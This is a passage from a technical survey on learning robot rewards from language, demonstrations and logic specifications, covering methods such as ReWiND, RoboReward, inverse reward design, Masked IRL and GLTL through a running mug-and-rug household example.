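Some instructions were also ambiguous. For example, one house had two beds, and the robot could not ask which one the speaker meant.

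### A correct reward that a learner can't find

An exact planner needs a map, which a robot may not have in a new house. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained policies with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. They ran it with and without potential shaping, which guided the robot towards the goal but requires knowledge of the dynamics to compute.

| Reward | How the policy was found | Training tasks | New houses |
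|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL | Exact planner | 66.9 | 36.4 |
| LC-RL | DQN with shaping | 12.9 | 14.9 |
| LC-RL | DQN | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Regression | Exact planner | 86.1 | 65.7 |
| Regression | DQN with shaping | 54.7 | 57.5 |
| Regression | DQN | 7.5 | 9.2 |

DQN's success rate of 8.0% in new houses is mostly due to poor exploration rather than a failure of transfer, since it does just as badly in the houses where the network learned the reward. A robot that starts with random moves almost never finishes a task within the 30-step limit, so it rarely finds the large reward at the end.

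Shaping raises the score in new houses to 57.5% for regression but only to 14.9% for LC-RL. Fu and colleagues suggest that rewards from inverse reinforcement learning contain small errors that do not affect the optimal policy. Suppose the reward for the mug task mistakenly includes 0.1 per step beside the study window. With a discount of 0.95, staying there forever is worth 2, while delivering the mug by the edge route is worth 5.99, so an exact planner still delivers the mug. A learner that has never reached the kitchen has received only the 0.1 reward, so it stays by the window.

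AGILE's low scores may have a similar cause. This 2018 method by Bahdanau and colleagues trains a discriminator to judge whether a state satisfies the instruction. It excludes some of the robot's own states from the negative examples because they may be real successes. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, AGILE relied on DQN during training and completed none of the "move" tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how well its rewards would transfer with a better learner.

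*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, attributes many failures of language-based agents to poor grounding rather than poor optimisation. In the LC-RL experiments, both grounding and optimisation matter. Replacing the learned reward with regression raises success in new houses by 29.3 points when the planner is exact, but by only 1.2 points when the robot uses DQN without shaping.

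### Rewards for partial progress

Many newer reward models address the exploration problem by rewarding progress before the task is finished. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that most of these models take the goal as a language instruction. They also warn that one image may not show how far a task has progressed, because progress can depend on what happened earlier. Several recent models therefore take video as input.

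*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model mainly on successful demonstrations. The model's target is the fraction of the video that has passed, so the frame 4 seconds into a 10-second demonstration has a target of 0.4. If the instruction doesn't match the video, the target is 0 throughout. To teach the model about failure, ReWiND plays part of a video backwards. A reversed clip of a robot picking up a cup looks like the robot dropping it, and the target falls.

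The training data included about five demonstrations each of 15 to 20 tasks in the scene where the robot would work, and roughly 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. For a new instruction, the robot starts with a policy trained on the demonstrations and improves it by trial and error using the learned reward.

In a simulator, training with this reward reached a success rate of 79% on eight unseen tasks, almost twice that of the best competing reward. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the initial policy behaved reasonably. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with this reward raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while practice with the competing reward raised it from 8% to 10%. Two of the five tasks were of kinds seen in training, and the other three tested a cluttered scene, a new spatial arrangement and a new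 phrase, "the fruit-colored object".

These results show transfer to new instructions and some changes of scene, but the robot had demonstrations from its own workplace. Zhang and colleagues also trained the reward model without them and tested it on unseen tasks in two ways:

| Test of the reward (1 is best) | With demonstrations from the scene | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Does it rise over a successful video? | 0.79 | 0.77 |
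| Does it rank failures, near-successes and successes correctly? | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Without local demonstrations, the model still tracks progress through a successful video but is much worse at telling success from failure. A model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score on the first test. The 0.18 from the ranking test is more relevant to a robot learning in an unseen house, because most of its early attempts fail.

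ReWiND also relied on a person to say when the robot had succeeded, because the reward's range varied too much between unseen tasks for a fixed threshold to work. But a success signal alone was not enough, since policies trained in the simulator with only a bonus for success had success rates near zero.

### Judging unfamiliar tasks and scenes

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which take in images and text, can judge a robot's attempts without demonstrations from the scene. Each of 22 models received an instruction and a video and gave a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The benchmark has 2,831 episodes with human-checked scores, from 14 types of robot. None of its task descriptions appeared in the training data for the researchers' own two models.

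Their larger model had the lowest average error, at 0.665 points, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.811 for GPT-5 and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised for robotics. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Errors varied widely between datasets. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one set of robot videos and 1.366 on another. The researchers' own best model had an error of 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot, more than twice its average. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a model will work in a particular kitchen.

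The training data needed many examples of failure. Most robot videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues cut videos short or paired them with instructions the robot had not carried out. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became an example of failing to "clean the pot on the stove". Without these additions, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. The error hardly changed on videos from one robot platform that already included real failures, so testing on that platform alone would not have revealed the problem.

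They then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks in settings that were new to the reward model. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Here an instruction-conditioned reward worked in an unfamiliar scene without local demonstrations or a person to judge each attempt. Each result comes from only 20 trials, so the gaps between RoboReward and a person amount to five successes on one task and two on the other. The initial policy also made exploration much easier than in the LC-RL experiments. Training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 per attempt, so the robot had at least 85 attempts. Even at a 5% success rate, about four of those would succeed and give the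 robot something to learn from.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combined ReWiND's progress targets with comparisons between pairs of videos. Failed attempts are hard to score for progress but easy to rank below successful ones, so comparisons let the model learn from failures without progress labels. The researchers collected more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot and tested the model in six unfamiliar scenes at three institutions. Compared with the best earlier models, it ranked attempts 14% better on average and was 32% better at distinguishing successful attempts from poor ones. When it was used to train policies, success rates were 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative. These are relative gains, so they don't show how often a robot would succeed in a new home.

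### The rug in a video

The second half of the mug instruction would be a hard test for these models, because keeping off the rug concerns the robot's path rather than the final state. RoboReward's scoring rules refer to the final state, and a 5 means that it meets all the requirements. If the robot crosses the rug without leaving a mark, the final state is the same as if it had gone round, so both attempts could get a 5. A model that has the whole video could in principle detect the difference, but little in the rules requires it to.

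Robometer estimates progress from eight frames, evenly spaced from the start of the attempt to the current moment. In a one-minute video, the frames are about 8.6 seconds apart, so a robot could cross a corner of the rug between two of them. Even if a frame shows the robot on the rug, progress targets based on elapsed time measure how much of the task is done, not whether the robot crossed the rug. A robot that takes the shorter route across the rug may therefore seem to progress faster.

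## Feature weights and features that coincide in training

A network that scores whole videos has no penalty for the rug that an engineer could look up. A linear reward does, because it stores the objective as one weight per feature:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. With this form, we can work out exactly which weights the training data do not determine. Several recent methods use language to set those weights.

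### Directions that the data cannot determine

Let Φ(τ) be the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory τ, so that the return is w · Φ(τ). If moves are deterministic, a person in the maximum-entropy model prefers τ to τ′ with odds of exp(w · (Φ(τ) − Φ(τ′))). The data therefore depend on the weights only through differences between trajectories that the environment allows. Adding v to the weights changes nothing if

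v · (Φ(τ) − Φ(τ′)) = 0, for every pair of possible trajectories from the same start.

In the first flat, the two routes have these totals:

| Route | Mug in kitchen | On rug | On something blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the edge | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Over the rug | 0.74 | 2.57 | 2.57 |

Two routes give only one difference, which isn't enough to determine three weights. For example, a mug weight of 20 with a rug weight of −1.53 explains the person's choice exactly as well as 10 with −1. A third route that crosses one corner of the rug would distinguish between these two pairs of weights.

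The last two columns have equal values for every route, so the data determine only the sum of the rug and blueness weights. Weights of −0.5 and −0.5 fit as well as −1 and 0. Weights of −100 and 99 also fit equally well, but they would make a robot seek out blue surfaces that aren't rugs, such as a blue bath mat, and stay on them.

Blueness here is a spurious feature, meaning it accompanies the intended feature in training but occurs separately later. A feature that never occurs in training is a simpler case. Its total is 0 on every training route, so its weight could be anything.

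### The blue rug in numbers

Three hypotheses each have a prior probability of 1/3: only the rug matters (weights of −1 on the rug and 0 on blueness), only blueness matters (0 and −1), or both matter (−0.5 and −0.5). Demonstrations in the first flat leave these probabilities unchanged. The speaker then adds "keep off the rug". Suppose people say this with probability 0.9 if only the rug matters, 0.1 if only blueness does, and 0.45 if both do.

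| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rug matters | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Blueness matters | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Both matter | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

A blue bath mat is penalized under the last two hypotheses. A robot that samples a hypothesis according to its probability therefore avoids the mat with probability 0.38, even though the speaker named the rug.

A robot that averages the weights instead gives the mat −0.22 per step. If the direct route takes six steps, with the second and third on the mat, this robot values it at 6.96. It will take a seven-step route around the mat, worth 6.98, but not an eight-step route, worth 6.63.

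Demonstrations help if they come from a flat where the features don't coincide. Suppose the robot can take a six-step route over the mat or an eight-step route that avoids it, and the person drives it over the mat. The probability that the mat carries a penalty falls from 0.38 to 0.28 after one such demonstration and to about 0.01 after ten.

### A weight for something that training never contained

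*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She wants it to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it, and a robot that follows the reward literally drives through lava if that is the shortest route.

Their remedy is to treat the reward that Alice wrote, the proxy, as evidence about the reward she had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ is the proxy's weights, the posterior over the true weights w is

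P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

φ̃ is the average feature totals that the robot collects in training when it follows the proxy, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy that Alice could have written.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is 0 for every possible proxy. Changing the lava weight in w therefore changes neither the exponential nor Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. For example, a uniform prior from −10 to 10 stays uniform, even if Alice gave lava a weight of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this posterior with cautious planning, which maximises reward under the worst sampled weights. As a result, the robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good.

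Z(w) is hard to compute because it requires solving a planning problem for each possible proxy. One approximation treats the behaviour that the proxy produces in training as if it had been demonstrated β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

In the experiments, the training grid maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. The robot that inferred a posterior over reward weights entered lava less often than the one that took the proxy reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no terrain labels and saw 50 numbers per square. It still avoided lava when the proxy was a linear function of those numbers. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no category for lava and could label a lava square as a target. A posterior over weights can't represent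 uncertainty about a feature the robot doesn't have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward.

The rug and its colour correspond to the two sensors in another of their tests. The sensors give matching readings for every square in training, but in the test maps one reads lava as a target and the other reads it as grass. Whichever sensor the proxy used, the posterior assigns the same probability to a reward based on either one, so the robot goes to a target that both sensors read as a target.

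This response is safe, but it ignores the evidence in the designer's choice of feature. If Alice writes a weight of −1 for "rug", she is probably thinking of rugs, but the method uses only the robot's resulting behaviour in the first flat. A weight of −1 for "blue" gives the same behaviour there, so the three hypotheses stay at 1/3 each, and the mat carries a penalty with probability 0.67.

The designer can supply more evidence by writing a proxy reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these proxies into one posterior, assuming that each depends only on the true reward and its own environment. It also points out that maximising expected reward under this posterior is the same as using the posterior's average weights. All of this assumes that the robot knows which environment the designer wrote each proxy for and, as *Active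 Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out, which other proxies were available.

### What the choice of words adds

The flight-booking model of Lin and colleagues uses both the behaviour that an instruction produces and its wording. For an instruction u, weights w and a set of options M, it assumes

P(u | w, M) = α P_action(u | w, M) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | w)

P_action is high if the words would lead a listener to pick the best option in M. P_reward is high if the words describe the speaker's preferences, regardless of the options available. α measures how nearsighted the speaker is. A speaker with α = 1 cares only about the current booking, while a speaker with α = 0 cares only about describing preferences that will apply to later bookings.

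In the blue-rug case, the same route is best under all three hypotheses, so P_action is the same for all of them. This example assumes that P_action is 0.5 and uses the likelihoods from the table above as P_reward.

| α | Probability that the blue mat carries a penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.67 |

When α is 1, the words give no information about colour, as with the earlier speaker who chose words only by their effect in the first environment.

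The collected instructions include both nearsighted and descriptive ones. "i like the flight that is $64" picks out one option, while others list airlines to avoid. Many are in between, such as "one stop that is short". Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5 throughout, which gave the 59.1% accuracy on new sets of flights. Using the right answer to choose the better of the action-only and wording-only versions in each round would have given 62.9%, so a model that could distinguish the two kinds of instruction would do somewhat better.

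Wording also helps most at the start, because speakers tend to keep mentioning the same one or two extreme preferences. Each choice of flight gives some information about all eight features, so choices become more useful as they accumulate.

Two aspects of the design make the task easier than inferring preferences in a household. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 utterances in 813 games and tested on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players understood each other best. Every preference was also a weight on one of eight known features. If a traveller wants a particular flight because a friend is on it, no setting of those weights can represent that preference, and the model would attribute the choice to the price or the airline.

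### High test accuracy and a wrong reward

Spurious features can make a learned reward fail even if the environment never changes. Tien, He and colleagues trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 pairwise comparisons of trajectories in each of three simulated robot tasks (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022). They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

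| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on it | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor optimisation doesn't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the unsuccessful policy, which folded the arm and spun it, scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the successful policy scored only 3.4.

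In the feeding task, for example, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, where its distance from the mouth equals its signed position along one axis. The learned reward used the signed position and increased as that number fell. A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth is at +10, and one 10 cm behind it is at −10. Both are the same distance from the mouth, but the learned reward was higher at −10. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, where the learned reward was highest. Few of the compared trajectories went there, so test accuracy stayed high.

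When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant joint angles and speeds from the inputs in the reaching task, performance improved greatly, almost in proportion to the number removed, but accuracy on test comparisons improved only slightly. They chose these benchmarks because the problem occurs in them, so the results show that it can be severe but not how often it arises. They distinguish this problem, a fault in the reward itself, from cases where a policy learns the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) named the problem "reward confusion".

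Rewards for text have similar faults. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a reward model for a chatbot may respond to the length or style of an answer instead of its quality. The paper proposes splitting the model's internal representation into factors that determine the reward and factors that don't, and filtering out the latter.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use unlabelled examples from the new setting. One part of their model learns to tell the old setting from the new one, and the rest learns to make them indistinguishable while still predicting human preferences in the old one. When they transferred preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. The method doesn't require anyone to name a feature, but it cannot determine which correspondence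 is right. If it is trained to make a flat with a blue mat indistinguishable from a flat with a blue rug, it could well match the mat to the rug.

### Masks that mark what matters

Someone who knows which inputs are irrelevant can remove them, as Tien and colleagues did by hand. A language model may be able to identify them from the instruction. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) tried this on the flight data, using a language model to turn each traveller's description into a list of relevant features. Masked IRL applies the idea to a robot arm.

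In that system, a language model reads the instruction and a description of the state, and marks each component of the state as relevant or not. During training, the learner adds a random number between 0 and 1 to an irrelevant component j and penalises any change in the reward:

λ Σ | r(s with component j changed) − r(s) |

The sum covers all visited states and all components marked irrelevant, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The learner adds the penalty to the usual loss for fitting the demonstrations.

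For a linear reward, the average change is half the size of the component's weight. All pairs of weights for "rug" and "blue" that add up to −1 fit the demonstrations equally well, so if the mask marks only "blue" as irrelevant, any λ above 0 is enough to put the whole −1 on "rug", where the penalty is smallest. But if the model marks "rug" as irrelevant and "blue" as relevant, the same small penalty puts all the weight on "blue", and the demonstrations in the first flat do nothing to prevent this. If it marks both as relevant, the penalty doesn't favor any of these pairs over the others.

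Hwang and colleagues compared this soft penalty with a hard mask that sets irrelevant components to zero. Their simulated version of the mug-and-laptop task had 242 possible combinations of preferences about five features. When the masks came from a language model, the hard version did badly, probably because it deleted components that mattered. The soft version still did well, because demonstrations can override a wrong mask wherever they contain evidence against it. On average, a reward model with the same design but no masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

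They measured mask errors using precision and recall. Precision is the share of components marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant components that the model marked.

| Instruction given to the language model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous ("Stay away") | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |

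Low precision is less harmful than low recall, because an extra component only leaves a tie unbroken, while a missing one means that the penalty works against a feature the person cares about. The model missed no components when the instructions were clear.

To clarify an ambiguous instruction, a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person may have been avoiding or approaching. This raised precision but not recall. The model's suggestions included the correct reading 76.4% of the time. For training, the researchers used suggestions from the most accurate of five rounds. In a household, nobody could identify that round without already knowing what the speaker meant.

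The team recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real robot arm. They used the learned rewards to choose among recorded trajectories, and measured how much true reward each choice lost compared with the best trajectory. Masks from a language model reduced this loss by 44.8% compared with using no masks, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%.

A mask can only remove information from the state. The state in these experiments had 19 numbers, which gave the gripper's position and orientation and the positions of the person, laptop and table, but not whether the mug was full. If the speaker cares about the laptop only when there is coffee in the mug, then even with a perfect mask, the reward will be the same whether the mug is full or empty.

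### Reasons attached to comparisons

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask people to give a reason with each comparison, such as "because the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, needs no list of features. One network turns a trajectory into a vector φ, and a fixed language model turns the instruction into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ, all of the same length. The reward is φ · θ.

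ReCouPLe splits φ into a part parallel to ψ and a part perpendicular to it, which splits the reward in the same way. Training makes the first part explain which trajectory the person preferred. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the second part to be equal for both trajectories.

For example, suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for size and the second for redness, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). Picking up a large red cube has φ = (1, 1) and a reward of 1.4, while picking up a small blue one has φ = (0, 0) and a reward of 0. Size contributes 0.8 to this difference and redness contributes 0.6. The equality term adds a penalty of 0.6², or 0.36, for redness, which the network can reduce by ignoring colour.

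In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and the researchers swapped the colours for testing. The table shows how often the reward preferred the right trajectory after the swap, where guessing would score 0.5:

| Task and input | Without reasons | ReCouPLe, strict version |
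|---|---|---|
| Pick up, object positions, trained on two tasks | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| Pick up, images, trained on two tasks | 0.167 | 0.707 |
| Pick up, images, trained on four tasks | 0.533 | 0.960 |
| Pull, object positions, trained on four tasks | 0.907 | 0.860 |

A score of 0.167 is far worse than guessing, so that reward depended on colour. The task instruction was "pick up the larger cube", but having the word "larger" in the learner's input was not enough to make the reward depend on size.

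Giving the reason its own axis doesn't guarantee that either. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, the network could represent redness along the axis for "larger" and satisfy every part of the training. The second task makes this harder because it gives the same reason when the larger cube is blue. The network could still learn "red when picking up, blue when placing", but size is a simpler rule. Similarly, "because it stayed off the rug" would help little if the robot had seen only one rug, a blue one. It would also need to be given that reason in a flat with a rug of another colour.

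People would not have to explain every choice, since accuracy on the first task in the table was 0.783 with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons. With 16 phrasings of the reason, accuracy on that task rose from 0.820 to 0.867. Transfer was weaker, and the reward scored 0.663 on a pick-and-place task that it had not trained on, compared with 0.547 without reasons.

All the reasons came from a program that knew the true reward, and the paper acknowledges that ReCouPLe assumes reliable reasons. A wrong reason could seriously harm learning. If someone says "because it's red" when size is what matters, the strict version is trained to explain the preference by redness and to treat everything else, including size, as equal. A looser version, which only requires the stated reason to outweigh the rest, would leave more room for correction. It did better when the reasons varied widely across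 comparisons, but reached only 0.633 on the first task in the table.

### Mapping new objects onto old ones

GIFT keeps the learned weights fixed and changes how the robot describes the new environment. It first gives a language model pairs of trajectories, one that the person preferred and one from another source, such as a shortest-path planner, and prompts it to infer what the person was trying to achieve. In a new scene, GIFT uses the model to determine whether each unfamiliar object plays the same role as an object from training. If it does, the reward is computed as if it were that object; otherwise, it counts as a distractor.

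For example, if a person packs a paintbrush and the model infers the intent "pack art supplies", it groups modelling clay with the paintbrush and leaves out a toothbrush. A method based on similar wording tends to group the toothbrush with the paintbrush and leave out the clay.

Amin and colleagues tested four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects in total. They scored how often the reward picked the trajectory that the person would prefer, and compared GIFT with matching by image, matching by text and a language model that had no inferred intent. GIFT did 7% better than the next best method on the tasks of carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill, and 20% better on packing a bag and filling a drawer. The last two tasks have several plausible intents, so an inferred intent should matter most there.

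With GIFT, the colour of the rug matters only if it appears in the intent that the language model infers. The demonstrations fit both "keep the wheels off floor textiles" and "protect the antique rug", and the inferred intent could be either. Under the first, a blue bath mat counts as a rug and carries a reward of −1 per step. Under the second, the mat is a distractor and has no penalty. The choice that the weights left open now depends on the wording of the intent, which a person can at least read and object to.

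Amin and colleagues note that the model may choose an intent that is too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT does not abstain when its choice is uncertain. They ran each mapping ten times and kept the most common answer, which removes random errors but not consistent ones. They also supplied the name of every object, so the experiments don't test what happens when a camera system mislabels a mat as a rug.

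A feature absent from training is a more serious problem. If the new flat has wet paint on the floor and the old one had nothing like it, the model would have to treat the paint either as a rug, which happens to work, or as a distractor, and therefore as harmless. Inverse reward design would leave the feature weight for wet paint uncertain.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

When someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the push also changes the arm's path, its posture and its distance from everything else on the table. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the person rearrange the scene instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion doesn't change, only the moved objects can explain the improvement.

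Editing the environment can change feature totals in a way that no choice of route could. Suppose a person slides a blue bath mat under the robot's path and says that the motion is as good as before. Only the total for "on something blue" has changed, so under the linear reward its weight must be 0. Rolling up the rug would not separate the weights for the rug and for blueness, because it changes both totals together.

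Ngui and colleagues tested a scene with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that didn't matter. With corrections to the robot's path, all of their models learned a high cost around both objects instead of only the laptop. With edits that moved the laptop away, one model, which receives the robot's position relative to each object as an input, learned a cost close to the true one. Two others, which had to learn such relations, spread the cost over too wide an area. An earlier method that received only positions could not connect the cost to the laptop.

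The designer lists each object's type and attributes by hand, such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. This rules out feature errors from a language model, but the list can still lack a feature that is needed. An edit also shows which object matters but not which of its properties makes it matter. Moving the only laptop in the scene doesn't show whether the person cares about laptops or about anything that coffee would ruin. The virtual scene makes it possible to find out, because the person can change one attribute at a time, for instance by swapping a full cup for an empty one.

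The evidence so far comes from simulated scenes, and Ngui and colleagues, who knew which object to move, made all the edits themselves. A home user who dislikes where the robot is going might push the laptop and the cup aside together, and the two would coincide again.

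## Temporal-logic formulas in new tasks and new places

Even when a weight is on the right feature, someone still has to choose its size. With a rug weight of −1, the robot crosses the rug when the detour gets long, while a weight of −100 can keep it from leaving the study. A temporal-logic formula has no weights. It specifies which events must happen, which must not, and in what order, and each run either satisfies it or doesn't.

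### From a formula to an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment. It combines them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators for time, including F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). For example, if k stands for "mug in kitchen" and r for "on rug", then ¬r U k means that k holds at some point and that r does not hold before then.

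The mug instruction could mean F k ∧ G ¬r or just ¬r U k. Under the first formula, the robot must stay off the rug for good. Under the second, the ban ends with the delivery, so the robot may drive back over the rug. (Neither can refer to "every mug" in a flat with an unknown number of mugs, which a program can do.)

As Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, explain, every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks progress. At each step it reads which propositions hold and moves to its next state. The automaton for F k ∧ G ¬r needs three states:

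| Current state | Next state if neither holds | If only k holds | If r holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | Carrying | Delivered | Failed |
| Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A run satisfies the formula if the automaton visits an accepting state, here Delivered, infinitely often. On the route round the edge, the automaton stays in Carrying for nine steps and moves to Delivered on the tenth. On the other route, it moves to Failed as soon as the robot touches the rug and stays there whatever the robot does next. The automaton for ¬r U k is similar but never leaves Delivered.

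A planner pairs each state of the flat with a state of the automaton and searches for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. It needs a labelling function, which gives the propositions that hold in each state of the flat. If a builder moves the kitchen door, the formula and its automaton stay the same, and the planner computes a new route. In a different building, the labelling function has to change as well as the route, because different squares are labelled "kitchen" and "rug".

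### Why a penalty may need retuning

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that reward values that work in one environment often fail in another. In a version of their example set in the flat, the robot can cross a corner of the rug in one step, or go along the edge, where its wheels catch in the fringe with probability p and leave it stuck on the rug forever. The robot should maximise the probability of delivering the mug without touching the rug. That probability is 0 for the corner and 1 − p for the edge, so the edge is better for any p below 1.

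Now suppose an engineer gives the robot a reward of 1 for delivery and −c for each step on the rug, with a γ of 0.8. The two routes are worth:

corner: 0.8 − c
edge: 0.8(1 − p) − 5pc

The 5 is 1 / (1 − 0.8), the discounted number of steps that a stuck robot spends on the rug. The edge is worth more only if

c(1 − 5p) > 0.8p

If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works, so the engineer might choose 0.2. If the fringe wears and p rises to 0.15, the robot will cross the corner under a penalty of 0.2, and the engineer needs one above 0.48. Once p reaches 0.2, no penalty works, because raising it hurts the edge route at least as much as the corner route.

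Under the formula ¬r U k, the edge is the better choice for every p below 1, because the automaton moves to Failed at the first touch and further steps on the rug make no difference. A reward that depends only on the robot's current position has to be the same for the first step on a given spot of the rug as for the hundredth.

This argument applies only to rewards without memory. Littman and colleagues themselves convert the formula into a reward of 1 for reaching an accepting state in the combined model. In this example, the engineer could also get the right behaviour without logic by ending the run at the first touch.

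The speaker may not want the same ranking everywhere either. If p is 0.99, the formula still ranks the edge, with its 99% chance of leaving the robot stuck on the rug, above one certain step across the corner. That could be right if the speaker meant "keep off the rug" as an absolute prohibition, but it is absurd if they only wanted to reduce wear.

### Operators that expire

Ordinary LTL is hard to learn from experience. Suppose each step along the edge has a 0.0001 chance of touching the rug. A robot that works forever will eventually touch it, so G ¬r has probability 0. If the chance is instead 0, G ¬r has probability 1. No fixed number of test drives can reliably distinguish these two cases.

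Littman and colleagues therefore propose geometric LTL (GLTL), in which each temporal operator has a constant probability of expiring at each step. "Always" succeeds if it expires before a violation, while "eventually" and "until" fail if they expire before the robot reaches the goal. With an expiry probability of 0.01, the probability of satisfying "always off the rug" is 0.99 if the chance of touching the rug is 0.0001 per step, and 0.91 if the chance is 0.001. A small error in the estimated dynamics now causes only a small error in the probability of satisfying the formula.

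However, somebody has to choose the expiry probability, and the right choice depends on the size of the building. The table shows the probability of satisfying the GLTL version of ¬r U k for three routes:

| Route to the kitchen | Expiry probability 0.01 | Expiry probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, with a 20% chance of touching the rug | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 20 steps, no risk | 0.83 | 0.98 |
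| 60 steps, no risk | 0.55 | 0.94 |

With an expiry probability of 0.01, the robot takes the safe route if it is 20 steps long. In a larger building where the safe route takes 60 steps, the robot takes the risky route under the same formula. Lowering the expiry probability to 0.001 fixes this, but makes the result more sensitive to the dynamics. A 0.0001 per-step chance of touching the rug then reduces the probability of "always off the rug" to 0.91.

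Jackermeier and Abate face the same trade-off. They discount every step, and accept that the resulting policy may be less likely to satisfy the formula. If they discounted only visits to accepting states, a long safe route would not be penalised, but a robot that takes 10,000 steps to reach the kitchen would do as well as one that takes ten. A discount of 0.99 per step penalises long routes in much the same way as an expiry probability of 0.01.

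In one of Littman and colleagues' small demonstrations, an agent moved through a 25-square grid where moves went astray 2% of the time. It had to avoid blue squares until it reached a red one, and then reach a green one. The agent went around a wall of blue squares to reach red, then through the wall to reach green, because the ban had ended. Similarly, if "keep off the rug" is translated into an "until" formula, the robot will be free to cross the rug after it delivers the mug.

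### Reusing skills for a new formula

Sometimes the task changes and the flat doesn't. The speaker may want the mug in the kitchen and then a book in the study, still without touching the rug. Most earlier methods learned a policy for every new formula from scratch. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *LTL-Transfer*, reuse parts of old policies:

1. Learn policies for a set of training formulas.
2. Run each policy many times from every starting position, and record which automaton transitions it triggers.
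3. Store each combination of policy and transition as a skill with two labels: the condition that holds while the skill runs, and the condition that ends it.
4. Build the automaton for the new formula and prune every transition that no skill matches.
5. Find the remaining paths to an accepting state, and run the matching skill most likely to make progress along one of them.
6. If a skill makes no progress, discard it and try another. Report failure if none is left.

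A skill matches under the stricter of two rules if the new formula's transition allows everything that the skill's labels allow. Suppose the robot learned to reach the kitchen from the formula F k. The label for running the skill is "not yet in the kitchen", which allows the rug. The skill therefore doesn't match ¬r U k, even if the learned route happens to avoid the rug. If the robot has no other skill, it does not start.

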